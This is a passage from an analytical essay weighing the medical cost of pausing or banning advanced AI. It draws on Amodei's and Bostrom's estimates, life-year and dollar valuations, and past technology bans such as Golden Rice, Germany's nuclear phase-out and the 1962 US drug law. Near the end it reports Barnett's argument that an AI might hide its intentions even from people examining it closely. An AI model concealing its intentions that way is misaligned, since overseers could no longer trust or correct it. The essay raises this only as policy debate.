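To reduce failures in phase 2, more capable AI will have to improve people's understanding of biology. Anthropic claimed an advance of that kind on 23 September 2026. Its biologists had asked Claude to search DNA databases for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 AI agents worked through more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours, picked out 3,500 and narrowed them to the 20 most promising. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme found in viruses that infect bacteria.

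The pattern resembles one in CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that the new system might also edit genes, but nobody has shown what the system does. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, called the results interesting but preliminary, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Anthropic has not published the work in a peer-reviewed journal.

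A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years but had not yet published its findings. For three years, the group had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key results with it. Mestre worries that Anthropic trained later models on this material, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists could not read them, and that it knew of no earlier published work on the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic acknowledged other researchers had already identified the enzyme. Anthropic claims credit for noticing the pattern beside the enzyme, but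 Mestre says his group had also found that more than a year earlier.

There is no public evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. Outsiders could judge better if Anthropic released its exact prompts and let an independent auditor search Claude's training data for his results.

The harm from a ban depends more on when the world would have learned of the system without Claude's search than on who deserves the credit. The search saved very little time if the Copenhagen group was close to publishing, but it might have saved years if nobody else had been looking. Anthropic itself estimates that an experienced scientist would need weeks to months to do the same analysis. Biologists still have to find out what the system does, and if it proves useful, a treatment based on it would need years of trials.

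### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* gives the most ambitious estimate of how much medical progress a ban might hold back. He predicts that powerful AI would achieve in 5 to 10 years what human biologists would have achieved in 50 to 100. He leads a company that sells AI, but he explains his reasoning in enough detail for readers to check it.

He assumes a very capable system, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It would do nearly everything a biologist does, including inventing new methods and directing experiments through robots or human assistants. Anyone who doubts AI will become this capable can reject this assumption, but if they are right, a ban would also give up much less.

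His next premise is that a few discoveries drive most progress in biology. He estimates that major discoveries come about once a year and together account for more than half of all progress. They are usually new ways of measuring or altering living things, and his examples include CRISPR gene editing.

He then argues that these discoveries are scarce because talented researchers are scarce. The same people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Scientists knew of CRISPR in the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. He guesses from this that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

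The tenfold speedup is the weakest step, because the whole result depends on it. Ten times the normal pace for 5 to 10 years gives 50 to 100 years of progress. The people who make several discoveries may also have the best equipment and the most money. CRISPR's usefulness looks obvious only in hindsight. In the 1980s it was one of many unexplained features of bacteria, most of which never became useful. Anthropic's enzyme is in the same position today. AI found it quickly, but only experiments can show whether it is useful.

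Amodei accepts that experiments limit the pace of research. Biologists have to repeat some of them several times and wait for the results each time, which is why he is very sceptical that AI could achieve a century of progress in one year. But he thinks most discoveries don't depend on one another, so laboratories could pursue hundreds at once.

Finally, he expects each drug's trials to take about a year. He blames much of their present length on drugs that barely work, and points out that regulators approved mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months. The statistics partly support him, because the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect. If one drug needs a trial of 320 patients, a drug that works twice as well needs only about 80.

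Finding rare harms still takes many patients. If a drug seriously injures one person in 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one case is 8% among 80 patients and 95% among 3,000, roughly the number in Takeda's application. Trials for slow diseases also take time, however well the drug works. A drug to prevent dementia, for example, has to be tested on people who may not develop it for a decade. COVID-19 was unusually quick to study because the virus spread so fast that many people in the placebo groups fell ill within months. Amodei hopes AI will build better laboratory models of disease, so that researchers can predict more of these results without waiting.

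ProMarket's essay takes the biological objection further, arguing that AI designs molecules well because chemistry has firm rules and plentiful data. Researchers understand the causes of disease only in fragments, and much of the data is missing or unreliable. More intelligence may not help if the necessary facts are not in any database. Amodei would reply that his virtual biologist could collect new data, whereas today's drug-design software mostly analyses existing data.

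He may be right about discoveries but wrong about trials. If trials still take six years after 0.4 years of early work, then ten years after powerful AI arrived, patients would have drugs from only the first 3.6 years of faster research. At ten times the normal pace, that is 36 years' worth of discoveries. One-year trials would raise it to 86 years' worth. After five years, patients would have no drugs from the faster research if trials took six years, and 36 years' worth if they took one. These figures also assume that hospitals could run up to ten times as many trials, which would take far more patients and staff unless the drugs worked well enough for smaller trials.

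Slow trials are therefore a stronger objection to Amodei's dates than to his claim about the pace of discovery. They also don't shorten the delay that a ban causes. If a ban postpones powerful AI by five years, every drug that depends on it arrives five years late, whether its trials take one year or six, though the loss begins later when trials are longer.

Amodei's estimate could also be too low. He mostly considers AI about as good as the best human scientists, and it might become much better than that. He says he is open to the idea that AI could produce 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

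### Whether narrow medical AI would be enough

Several of the proposed laws would exempt at least some specialised medical AI. If narrow systems could do most of what general ones would do for medicine, such an exemption would prevent most of the harm a ban would do to medicine.

Narrow AI has a strong record in designing molecules. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, won its creators a Nobel Prize, and Shah and colleagues credit it with an understanding of proteins far beyond any human's. The biotechnology company Absci can design a working antibody by testing fewer than a hundred candidates, where older methods screened millions of compounds. Rentosertib also came from specialised software. So far, the best evidence that AI helps patients comes from tools like these, and nobody has shown that general AI can make trials much shorter or more successful.

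Narrow tools also depend heavily on past examples. Stańczak and Niazi (2026), in *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, describe an independent test of programs that predict how a drug attaches to a protein. The programs were much less accurate when the drug and protein differed from those in their training data, and seemed largely to repeat that data. Stańczak and Niazi conclude that AI has not yet reduced the failure rate in trials. They also found no case in which a small molecule designed by generative AI against a truly new and difficult cancer target had reached human trials.

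Choosing a good target may need a more general system. A researcher has to combine genetic studies, old trial results and laboratory observations, notice where they conflict, and design an experiment to resolve the conflict. Amodei's argument depends on AI that can do this whole job, and he describes AlphaFold as a narrow tool in a narrow domain. Even Anthropic's enzyme search, which looks like a task for specialised software, used a general model. If the law exempted general models already on sale, laboratories could still use them to write code and draft documents, but would miss any improvement in AI's ability to judge which biological ideas are right.

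If narrow AI makes the early work ten times as fast and raises phase 1 success to 87%, as in the earlier examples, a drug takes 6.4 years, and 17 of every 100 drugs that enter trials are approved. If general AI would also have raised phase 2 success from 40% to 60% and halved the length of trials, a drug would have taken 3.4 years, and 26 of every 100 would have been approved. In that case, a ban that exempted narrow AI would delay each drug by three years and result in nine fewer approvals for every 100 drugs that enter trials. If general AI would have changed nothing in trials, a ban with that exemption would cause no delay and lose no approvals.

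A halt lasting decades could hold medicine back much more than one lasting a few years, because good targets could run short. For a few years, narrow tools and existing general models might find enough promising molecules to keep trial centres busy. But MIRI researchers Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher (2025) think researchers might need decades to learn how to resume safely. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they favour an international halt and list slower benefits from AI among its drawbacks.

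Results from phase 2 would help settle the question. If the true pass rate for AI-discovered drugs were 60%, researchers would need roughly 50 completed trials to distinguish it reliably from the usual 40%, and Jayatunga and colleagues had only ten. The results would be most useful if companies reported separately on drugs with new targets and recorded whether they used a specialised or a general system to choose each target. Rentosertib's phase 3 trial will add one important data point on specialised software.

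Researchers could get evidence sooner by using both general and specialised AI to predict the results of trials already underway, and publishing the predictions before the results came in. Insilico already uses a specialised program to forecast trials. If general models consistently did better, and kept improving from one generation to the next, a ban on new ones would probably deprive patients of some drugs even if it exempted narrow AI. A laboratory could also give all its teams the same specialised tools, give a randomly chosen half of the teams a general AI agent as well, and count how many of each group's proposed targets held up in experiments.

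## Counting the lives lost to delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. INED's *All countries*, a table from France's institute for population research, gives a slightly higher figure of 64 million for 2026, based on United Nations projections of 7.7 deaths per 1,000 people in a population of 8.3 billion. At 62 million a year, 310 million people would die during a five-year delay. That is an upper limit on the deaths the delay would cause, because AGI would not have prevented all of them. Car crashes and wars would still have killed people, and patients would still have died while new drugs went through trials.

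### A formula for the extra deaths

Let s be the share of deaths that AI-driven medicine would eventually prevent, over and above those that other medicine would prevent anyway. If a ban postpones that medicine by D years, then

extra deaths = s × D × deaths per year.

A five-year delay therefore means about 31 million lives lost if s is 10% and 155 million if s is 50%. Nobody knows the value of s, which depends largely on whether AI can work out what causes the diseases of old age. Drug trials have so far provided little evidence about that.

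The formula leaves out how quickly the cures would spread. The table gives the extra deaths from a five-year delay when s is 50%, first if the cures reach everyone at once and then if they spread steadily over 20 years.

| Years after AI-driven medicine would have begun | Cures reach everyone at once | Cures spread over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 155 million | 19 million |
| 5 to 20 | None | 116 million |
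| 20 to 25 | None | 19 million |
| Total | 155 million | 155 million (before rounding) |

The totals match because the delayed world makes the same progress five years late. On any given date, it has had all the years of progress that the other world has had except the latest five. Once the cures have spread as far as they ever will, those five missing years are years in which medicine would have prevented half of all deaths. In symbols, if a(t) is the share of deaths prevented t years after the cures begin to arrive, the extra deaths up to year H are

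deaths per year × the area under a(t) between H − D and H.

When a(t) has levelled off at s, that area is s × D, whatever path it took to get there.

How quickly cures spread determines when the extra deaths occur and who dies. If cures arrive all at once, everyone who dies because of the delay dies in the first five years, and most of them are already old or ill when the ban begins. If cures take 20 years to spread, three-quarters of the extra deaths occur between the fifth year and the twentieth, and many of those people are middle-aged today.

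The result depends on a constant number of deaths a year, but that number is likely to rise. StatisticsTimes' *World death and birth rate*, which also uses United Nations data, projects that deaths will overtake births in 2084, after decades of around 130 to 140 million births a year. If cures came slowly, the loss would then be larger, because more of it would fall in years when more people die. Ordinary research could make the loss smaller. If AGI would have produced a cure in 2035, a ban postpones it to 2040, and human scientists find the same cure in 2037, patients go without it for two years instead of five.

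### Deaths and years of life

Medicine can only postpone a death. A new drug may save a woman from a heart attack at 70, but she may then die of cancer at 75. If AI would have cured the cancer too, the formula counts her twice. Since everyone dies once, the number of deaths over a long enough period would be about the same with or without the delay, but people would lose years of life.

Preventing a death can add few years of life. According to *Extracellular Matrix Dynamics as an Emerging yet Understudied Hallmark of Aging*, eliminating cancer would lengthen the average life by only about 2.2 years, because people who escape cancer soon become likely to die of something else. If cancer causes a fifth of deaths, that gain averages 11 years for each person cancer would have killed. At 11 years each, 155 million deaths amount to 1.7 billion lost years of life. Curing a disease that kills small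 children could add 60 years or more per death prevented.

Counting life-years still leaves out illness that doesn't kill. *The economic value of targeting aging* (Scott, Ellison and Sinclair, 2021) calculates what Americans would pay for longer and healthier lives. A 60-year-old would pay roughly $260,000 to $290,000 for an extra year of life expectancy with no improvement in health at any age, and about $540,000 to $570,000 for an extra year of good health within a life of the same length. If AI would do as much for arthritis and dementia as for fatal disease, a count of deaths could miss half the benefit or more.

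QALYs count both longer life and better health. If people would have lived the 1.7 billion lost years at an average of 0.7 of full health, the loss would be about 1.2 billion QALYs, plus any gains from better health in the years they live anyway. But QALYs give less weight to the survival of people who are chronically ill. *The Value of Health and Longevity* (Murphy and Topel, 2006) quotes scientific advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency, who knew of no published study in which such people were willing to pay less than others to live longer.

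### Bostrom's 1,400 years

Bostrom also counts years of life, but he expects far more from medicine. In his model, the average person alive today has 40 years left without superintelligence, roughly the difference between a global life expectancy of 73 and a median age of just over 30. With superintelligence, the same person has about 1,400 years left.

Bostrom gets the second number by assuming that rejuvenation treatments would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years (1 / 0.0007). He calls this conservative because most deaths at that age have external causes, such as accidents, which superintelligence might also reduce. But the estimate is conservative only if one already accepts that superintelligence would stop ageing.

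Most of his paper asks how much risk of catastrophe is worth accepting for such a prize. Setting that risk to zero gives the cost if the systems were safe. His first appendix uses a constant risk of death of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, until launch and 1/1,400 afterwards. If launch comes after D years, a person's remaining life expectancy is

40 × (1 − e^(−D/40)) + 1,400 × e^(−D/40).

The first term is the time a person can expect to live during the wait. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, multiplied by the 1,400 years that follow. For a five-year delay, the sum is 4.7 + 1,235.5, or about 1,240 years. An immediate launch would give 1,400 years, so the delay shortens each person's life by about 160 years on average.

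An annual death rate of 2.5% is too high for a short delay, because it implies more than 200 million deaths a year, over three times the actual number. An adult's risk of death rises with age, so someone aged 30 may well have 50 years left but is very unlikely to die in the next five. The world death rate in 2024 was 7.64 per 1,000, or about 0.76%, according to StatisticsTimes. At that rate, 3.7% of people die during the delay instead of 11.8%, and the loss falls to about 47 years per person.

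The 0.76% rate would be too low for a long delay, because people alive today will get older. After 40 years, 63% of them would be dead at Bostrom's rate and 26% at the 0.76% rate. The true share is probably in between.

A later appendix lets the death rate change after AGI becomes possible but before anyone deploys it. Bostrom tries a fall to 1/1,400 and a doubling to 1/20, but he never makes a person's risk rise with age. If other treatments had already cut everyone's risk to 1/1,400, a delay would not reduce anyone's life expectancy, though people might still miss out on better health.

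Some treatments for ageing could come from existing medicine. Scott and colleagues calculated that metformin, a diabetes drug, would raise life expectancy at birth by 2.9 years if it helped everyone over 75 as much as one study of diabetic men had suggested. They warned that large trials had not confirmed the effect. Bostrom doubts that death rates will fall quickly before superintelligence, because new treatments need long trials and then more time to reach most of the world.

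Treatments that superintelligence discovers could face the same obstacles, but Bostrom's model lowers the death rate on the day of launch. If the rate fell 15 years after launch, with or without a ban, the loss from a five-year delay would drop from 160 years per person to about 110, because almost a third of people would die before the treatments arrived either way. The earlier result that the speed of spread leaves the total unchanged still holds, because slower treatment shifts part of the loss onto people not yet born, whom Bostrom doesn't count.

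Most of the 160 years depends on ending ageing. He also considers a superintelligence that raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, for which his formula gives a loss of 2.4 years per person.

Discounting has a similarly large effect. Bostrom's second appendix reduces the weight of future years of life by 1.5%, 3% or 5% a year, on the view that people care less about what happens later. At 3%, a year of life a century from now counts about 5% as much as one now. The table gives the loss per person from a five-year delay with no risk of catastrophe, in discounted years of life.

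| Discount rate | Death rate of 2.5% before launch | Death rate of 0.76% before launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 47 |
| 1.5% | 7.0 | 2.1 |
| 3% | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 2.0 | 0.6 |

Someone who discounts the future at 3% therefore loses about one to three and a half years. Better health would raise the loss. If life after superintelligence were twice as good as life today, the same person would lose 11.3 QALYs instead of 3.5, using Bostrom's death rate.

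Even without discounting, few people would value 1,400 years of life 35 times as much as 40 years. In studies of how people trade off shorter and longer lives, people value each extra year less than the one before. With the middle value Bostrom takes from that research, 1,400 years would be worth about 14 times as much as 40.

### Putting a price on the lost years

Valuing 155 million deaths at $14.2 million each, the US Department of Transportation's figure for a statistical life, gives $2,200 trillion, nearly 20 times what the world produces in a year. The American figure of $14.2 million is a poor guide to these deaths, most of which are among older people in poorer countries.

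The value of a person's remaining life falls with age. Murphy and Topel, two economists at the University of Chicago, started from an average of $6.3 million for Americans between 25 and 55 and used data on wages and spending to estimate how the value changes over a lifetime. It peaks at about $7 million around the age of 30, then falls to $5 million at 50 and $2 million at 70. If the typical person whom AI would have saved is 70, applying the ratio of $2 million to $6.3 million reduces $14.2 million to about $4.5 million.

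People with lower incomes also have less money to spend on avoiding risk. In Murphy and Topel's model, a 1% rise in income raises the value of a year of life by more than 1.33%. They derived this from American data, so it may not apply well to other countries, but it gives a rough idea. If the world's average income is a quarter of America's, the value of a life falls to 0.25^1.33, or about 16%, of the American figure.

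| How to value each of 155 million deaths | Value of one death | Total |
|---|---|---|
| American average for adults | $14.2 million | $2,200 trillion |
| American aged 70 | $4.5 million | $700 trillion |
| World income, average adult | $2.2 million | $350 trillion |
| World income, aged 70 | $0.7 million | $110 trillion |

The highest total is 20 times the lowest, for the same number of deaths. The lower figures are closer to what the people concerned could pay, but they are hard to defend as a measure of how much anyone's death matters. In a country with a tenth of America's income, the same formula would count 21 deaths as equal to one American death. A government that wants to treat people equally can use one value for everyone, as long as it doesn't describe the total as money people would pay. It can also report the loss in QALYs instead of money.

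Published valuations of longer life avoid some of these problems, though they cover only the United States. Murphy and Topel estimate that a permanent 10% cut in deaths from all causes would be worth $18.5 trillion to present and future Americans, in 2004 dollars. At their discount rate of 3.5%, postponing a permanent benefit by five years reduces its value by about 16%, or $2.9 trillion in this case. About 2.4 million Americans died in 2000, so a 10% cut would have prevented 1.2 million deaths over five years. The loss is therefore about $2.4 million per death, close to the value they give for the life of a 70-year-old.

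Cures also cost money to provide. Murphy and Topel find that the growth in American health spending between 1970 and 2000 used up 36% of the value of the extra years of life gained. For women over 65, the extra spending exceeded the value of the years gained, though the comparison leaves out improvements in their quality of life. If the cost of AI-driven treatments also used up 36% of their value, the net loss from the delay would be about $1.9 trillion. If AI made treatment cheap, the net loss would be larger.

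Curing several diseases together is worth more than the sum of the separate cures, because someone who has been spared a heart attack has more to gain from a cure for cancer. Murphy and Topel estimate that the fall in death rates between 1970 and 2000 raised the value of further medical progress by 18%. Multiplying their figure for a 10% reduction in the death rate by five would therefore understate the value of halving it.

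Scott and colleagues get much larger sums by valuing slower ageing, which improves health as well as lengthening life. They value a slowdown that adds one year to American life expectancy at $38 trillion, and one that adds ten years at $367 trillion. At the same 16%, a five-year delay would cost about $6 trillion for the one-year gain and $58 trillion for the ten-year gain, the latter being almost two years of American output.

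Economists disagree widely about such values. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* cites an earlier study of a treatment that would make the risk of death climb 20% more slowly with age. That study valued the extra QALYs at $7.1 trillion over 50 years, less than a fifth of the value Scott and colleagues give for a single year of life expectancy.

None of these valuations can simply be scaled up to Bostrom's 1,400 years. Scott and colleagues find that a 40-year-old would pay $334,000 for the first year that slower ageing adds to life expectancy, but only $190,000 for the thirtieth. Their model does not estimate the value of a thousandth added year.

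Discounting matters much less for a short delay to ordinary medical progress than in Bostrom's model. At a discount rate of 3.5% a year, 155 million deaths count as 142 million if the cures would have reached everyone at once, and as 103 million if they would have taken 20 years to spread. The reduction is modest because the loss falls within 25 years, whereas most of the loss in Bostrom's model is years that people would have lived centuries from now.

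### Who would bear the loss

Old people are the most likely to die during a delay. If an 80-year-old has a one in three chance of dying in the next five years and a 30-year-old has a one in a hundred chance, the 80-year-old is 33 times as likely to miss a treatment that arrives five years late. Scott and colleagues find that willingness to pay for the first extra year of life expectancy from slower ageing also rises with age, from $263,000 at 20 to $380,000 at 80.

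Young people with a fatal disease are in the same position as the old. A 35-year-old with three years to live gets nothing from a cure that arrives in the fifth year. But if AI-driven medicine takes decades to arrive, most people who are now 80 would die before it came even without a ban, so the loss would fall mainly on people who are now middle-aged or younger.

The size and distribution of the loss depend on whether a death at 85 counts as much as one at 25, which is a moral question. On a view that Bostrom calls the "full cup", dying before about 70 is bad, but living far beyond 70 is not much better than living to 70. If that is right, many of the 155 million deaths would count for little.

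Bostrom rejects the view that extra years after 70 are worth little. He suggests that they seem so because old age now brings pain and dependence, which the new treatments would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. That is good evidence that old people value their time even when ill, though it doesn't settle how much weight society should give to their extra years compared with a child's.

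Most deaths each year occur outside rich countries. The table uses INED's figures for 2026 and omits Oceania, which has about 0.3 million deaths a year.

| Region | Deaths per year | Deaths per 1,000 people | Life expectancy | Deaths before age one per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 12 million | 7.5 | 64.4 | 41.9 |
| Asia | 35 million | 7.2 | 75.4 | 19.7 |
| Europe | 8.5 million | 11.4 | 79.6 | 3.2 |
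| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4.6 million | 6.8 | 76.2 | 12.2 |
| Northern America | 3.5 million | 8.9 | 80.1 | 4.6 |

About 95% of deaths happen outside Northern America, so a worldwide delay that began with an American law would do most of its harm elsewhere. The table gives crude death rates, which are not adjusted for age (Our World in Data, *Death rate*, 2024), and Europe's is the highest because its population is the oldest. Over five years, about 57 of every 1,000 Europeans will die, compared with 38 of every 1,000 Africans, so if a treatment reached everyone at the same time, a European would be more likely than an African to die waiting for it.

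Africans who die tend to be younger, so each loses more years of life. Bostrom adds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, even after allowing for their youth, and that people with hard lives have more to gain from a much better future. He concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner than healthy and comfortable people should. Giving extra weight to the worst-off would further increase the estimated harm from delay.

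How much poor countries would lose depends on whether the new medicine would reach them. At INED's rates, about two million African babies die each year before their first birthday. If Africa had Europe's infant death rate, the number would fall by about 1.8 million. Europe reached its rate with medicine and sanitation that already exist, so a ban on advanced AI would not prevent most of that improvement. African families lack clinics, clean water and money, and a laboratory discovery would not supply them.

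AGI might still save many of those children by making poor countries richer, or by giving every village the equivalent of a good doctor. Expensive treatments for ageing would probably reach rich patients first and poor ones many years later. A five-year delay would make both groups wait five years longer, so a poor patient who would have been treated in 2055 would have to wait until 2060.

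## What earlier technology bans cost and how long they lasted

Economists have estimated the cost of some earlier government restrictions on promising technologies. They had more evidence to work with than anyone estimating the cost of a ban on AGI. Germany's nuclear plants had run for decades before the government closed them, and doctors already knew how many children were dying from a lack of vitamin A.

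### Golden Rice in India

More than 125 million children under five don't get enough vitamin A. Between 250,000 and 500,000 children go blind from the deficiency each year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Golden Rice is rice with two added genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Scientists had a prototype in 1999 and expected the first commercial varieties by 2002, but ten years later India had still not approved Golden Rice.

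*The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) estimates how many disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), or healthy years lost to illness and early death, India could have avoided losing if it had grown Golden Rice during the ten years. On pessimistic assumptions, the rice would have saved about 204,000 DALYs a year, roughly 9% of those India loses to vitamin A deficiency. The ten-year total is 2.04 million, or 1.42 million after discounting at 3% a year.

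Wesseler and Zilberman estimated that the delay cost India $707 million, a small sum because they valued a year of healthy life at only $500. At $5,000, the loss would have been about $7 billion. Promoting the rice and maintaining the new varieties would have cost about $20 million.

They also asked how large a hidden harm the government must have feared to make waiting worthwhile. Suppose approval would bring a net benefit N, but officials fear that it would also cause an irreversible cost G. Each year there is a chance h that the doubt clears up, and when it does, there is a chance q that the fear proves groundless. If μ is the discount rate, waiting is the better choice when G is greater than

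N × (μ + (1 − q)h) / (μ + h).

Wesseler and Zilberman set N at $2.76 billion, μ at about 3%, h at 10% and q at 50%, which gives a feared cost of $1.7 billion. Waiting can be justified even if the feared cost is smaller than the benefit, because officials may learn that the cost doesn't exist and then approve the rice. The feared cost could include a minister's fear of losing an election, and need not involve any danger to health. The $1.7 billion is therefore the cost officials must have feared, whereas the $707 million is an estimate of what India lost.

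Critics objected that the rice was not ready in 2002, which would mean the regulations caused a shorter delay. For example, if farmers could not have planted it before 2008 under any rules, India lost four years of benefits by 2012 instead of ten, or about 0.8 million DALYs. Wesseler and Zilberman replied in *Golden Rice* (2016) that they took the date from experienced rice breeders, and that regulation slowed the breeding. Approval applied to one insertion of the genes, so breeders had to cross that version into local varieties instead of testing many versions at once.

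Critics also said that other ways of supplying vitamin A made the rice unnecessary. Wesseler and Zilberman answered that these had not ended vitamin A deficiency in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa. Their reply is reasonable, but in it they also claimed that the regulations cost "billions of dollars", more than the loss they had calculated for India.

### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Nuclear plants produced about a quarter of Germany's electricity before 2011. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Angela Merkel's government took eight older reactors offline. By May it had decided to close all seventeen of the country's reactors by 2022, and the last shut in 2023.

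The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated the cost in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, 2022). *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) explains that they trained a model on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict each German power plant's hourly output from demand, fuel prices, the supply of renewable power and the limits of the grid. They then compared the phase-out with a scenario in which Germany kept its reactors running.

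Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The economists put the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. An earlier working paper by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), which used data only up to 2017, estimated it at $12 billion. The phase-out also reduced the risk of an accident and the amount of nuclear waste, but the economists concluded that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the danger of an accident to think these benefits exceeded the cost.

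Defenders of the phase-out reply that Germany's emissions fell anyway. Ramana and Delumeau (2020) call it misleading to say that closing the reactors increased the use of coal. Energy Transition's *Renewables replace nuclear and lower emissions simultaneously* (2019) points out that Germany cut emissions most in electricity, the sector where it removed nuclear power, and dismisses as "revisionist history" talk of closing coal plants instead of reactors. But the fall in emissions doesn't show how far they would have fallen if Germany had kept its reactors.

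A better objection is that the phase-out may have led Germany to build wind and solar power faster, in which case some of that clean electricity should count as a benefit of the phase-out. Deschenes says the result holds after allowing for faster investment in renewables. The size of that allowance is still a matter of judgement, and may be the weakest part of any estimate. WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), a campaign group's report, assumes that the new renewables would have displaced coal if the reactors had stayed open. It estimates 24,000 premature deaths and €74 billion worth of extra carbon dioxide by March 2026. That is about €5 billion a year for carbon dioxide alone, whereas carbon dioxide can account for only a minority of the economists' €3 billion to €8 billion.

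### Drug approval after 1962

Until 1962, an American company could sell a new drug unless the FDA found within 180 days that the company had not shown it to be safe. Congress then required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe, removed the time limit, and gave the FDA control over how companies tested drugs on people.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) estimated how many new drugs would have appeared under the old law. He used figures from 1948 to 1962 to relate the number of new drugs each year to the size of the market and the number of drugs already developed. From this relationship, he projected about 41 new drugs a year from 1963 to 1970, while companies introduced about 16 a year.

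Peltzman estimated the consumer surplus from new drugs before and after the law and checked the results against experts' ratings. He found that patients lost far more by missing out on good drugs than they saved by not buying bad ones. The net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on all drug purchases, or $250 million to $500 million a year, according to a review of his work in Reason.

Peltzman blamed the law for the whole decline, which is a strong conclusion to draw from fifteen years of data. New drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, although his equation accounts for that fall. The United States got 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. This relative fall of 54% is a rough check on his equation, which implies a fall of 66% for 1966–71. The British comparison may understate the law's effect,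 because most of Britain's new drugs came from companies that also sold heavily in America and had to consider American rules.

His 5% to 10% also leaves out drug safety, a serious omission when judging a drug law. According to Reason, he argued that including safety would probably make the law look worse. Delaying a drug as important as streptomycin, which treats tuberculosis, would cost about $1 billion, and he thought such a loss at least as likely as a $100 million benefit from avoiding a drug disaster.

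Later work supports the view that faster approval can be very valuable. *Peltzman Revisited*, by the economist Casey Mulligan, finds that the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits because the vaccines improved health and changed the course of the whole economy. It also finds that easier approval of generic drugs (cheap copies of existing drugs) after 2017 discouraged some innovation, but lower prices more than made up for this. A pandemic is an extreme case, though, because most new drugs don't allow an economy to reopen.

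### Thalidomide

Delay has also prevented great harm. Doctors in Europe prescribed thalidomide to pregnant women for morning sickness, and about 10,000 babies worldwide were born with severe deformities. The FDA kept the drug off the American market because its reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly asked the manufacturer for better evidence of safety until reports of the deformities arrived from Europe. If thalidomide had been harmless, her caution would have deprived Americans of one more sedative for a year or two.

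The scandal helped pass the 1962 law that Peltzman studied. In an article that Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes at length, Charles Hooper and David Henderson argue that this law did more damage than the drug, because it kept companies from developing medicines and so led to "six decades of lost lives." They are right that the older law was enough to keep thalidomide off the market. But manufacturers had given the drug to some American doctors for experimental use, which the government barely supervised, and the new law addressed that. The claim about lost lives also depends on how many useful drugs would have appeared without the law, which becomes harder to estimate with each decade.

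Kelsey could wait for evidence on thalidomide because other countries had already approved it. If the United States paused AI alone, it could likewise watch whether foreign systems caused harm. But a catastrophe that began with a Chinese AI system might spread beyond China, whereas thalidomide taken by mothers in Europe could not injure babies in America.

### Two pauses that ended

In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying new genes might escape and spread disease. The pause ended in February 1975, when scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions matched to the risk of each experiment. One precaution was using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The National Institutes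 of Health issued rules in 1976 and relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen.

The other pause lasted about three years. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new gain-of-function research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, after the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing risky projects one at a time.

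There seems to be no estimate of either pause's cost comparable to those in the German and Indian studies. The DNA pause probably did little harm. Engineered bacteria were producing insulin for patients by 1982, and a pause of several months can't have delayed that by much, although the precautions kept slowing some laboratories. The harm from the virus pause is harder to judge. Supporters of the research say it helps scientists prepare for pandemics, but it is hard to name a vaccine that exists because of it, and a single laboratory accident could outweigh many years of benefits.

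The pause on virus research also returned in May 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the government had a new policy.

### Would an AI pause end?

Matthew Barnett compares pausing AI to halting electricity, and thinks a temporary pause could easily become a lasting one. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he gives a 10% to 50% chance that governments will delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. He separates earlier moratoriums that governments or scientists quickly lifted, including the two research pauses, from those that became indefinite, such as the bans on human cloning.

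Barnett argues that if a government stops AI because it might be dangerous, it will want proof of safety before it allows work to resume. But an AI might hide its intentions even from people who examine it closely, and he knows of no method that could prove it isn't doing so. He doubts that developers could meet such a standard within decades, let alone six months.

He adds that two pressures to keep the pause would grow with time. Chips would keep improving, so ending the pause could cause a sudden jump in what AI can do, which would make officials more reluctant to end it. People who feared for their jobs would also defend the pause, whether or not they cared about catastrophe.

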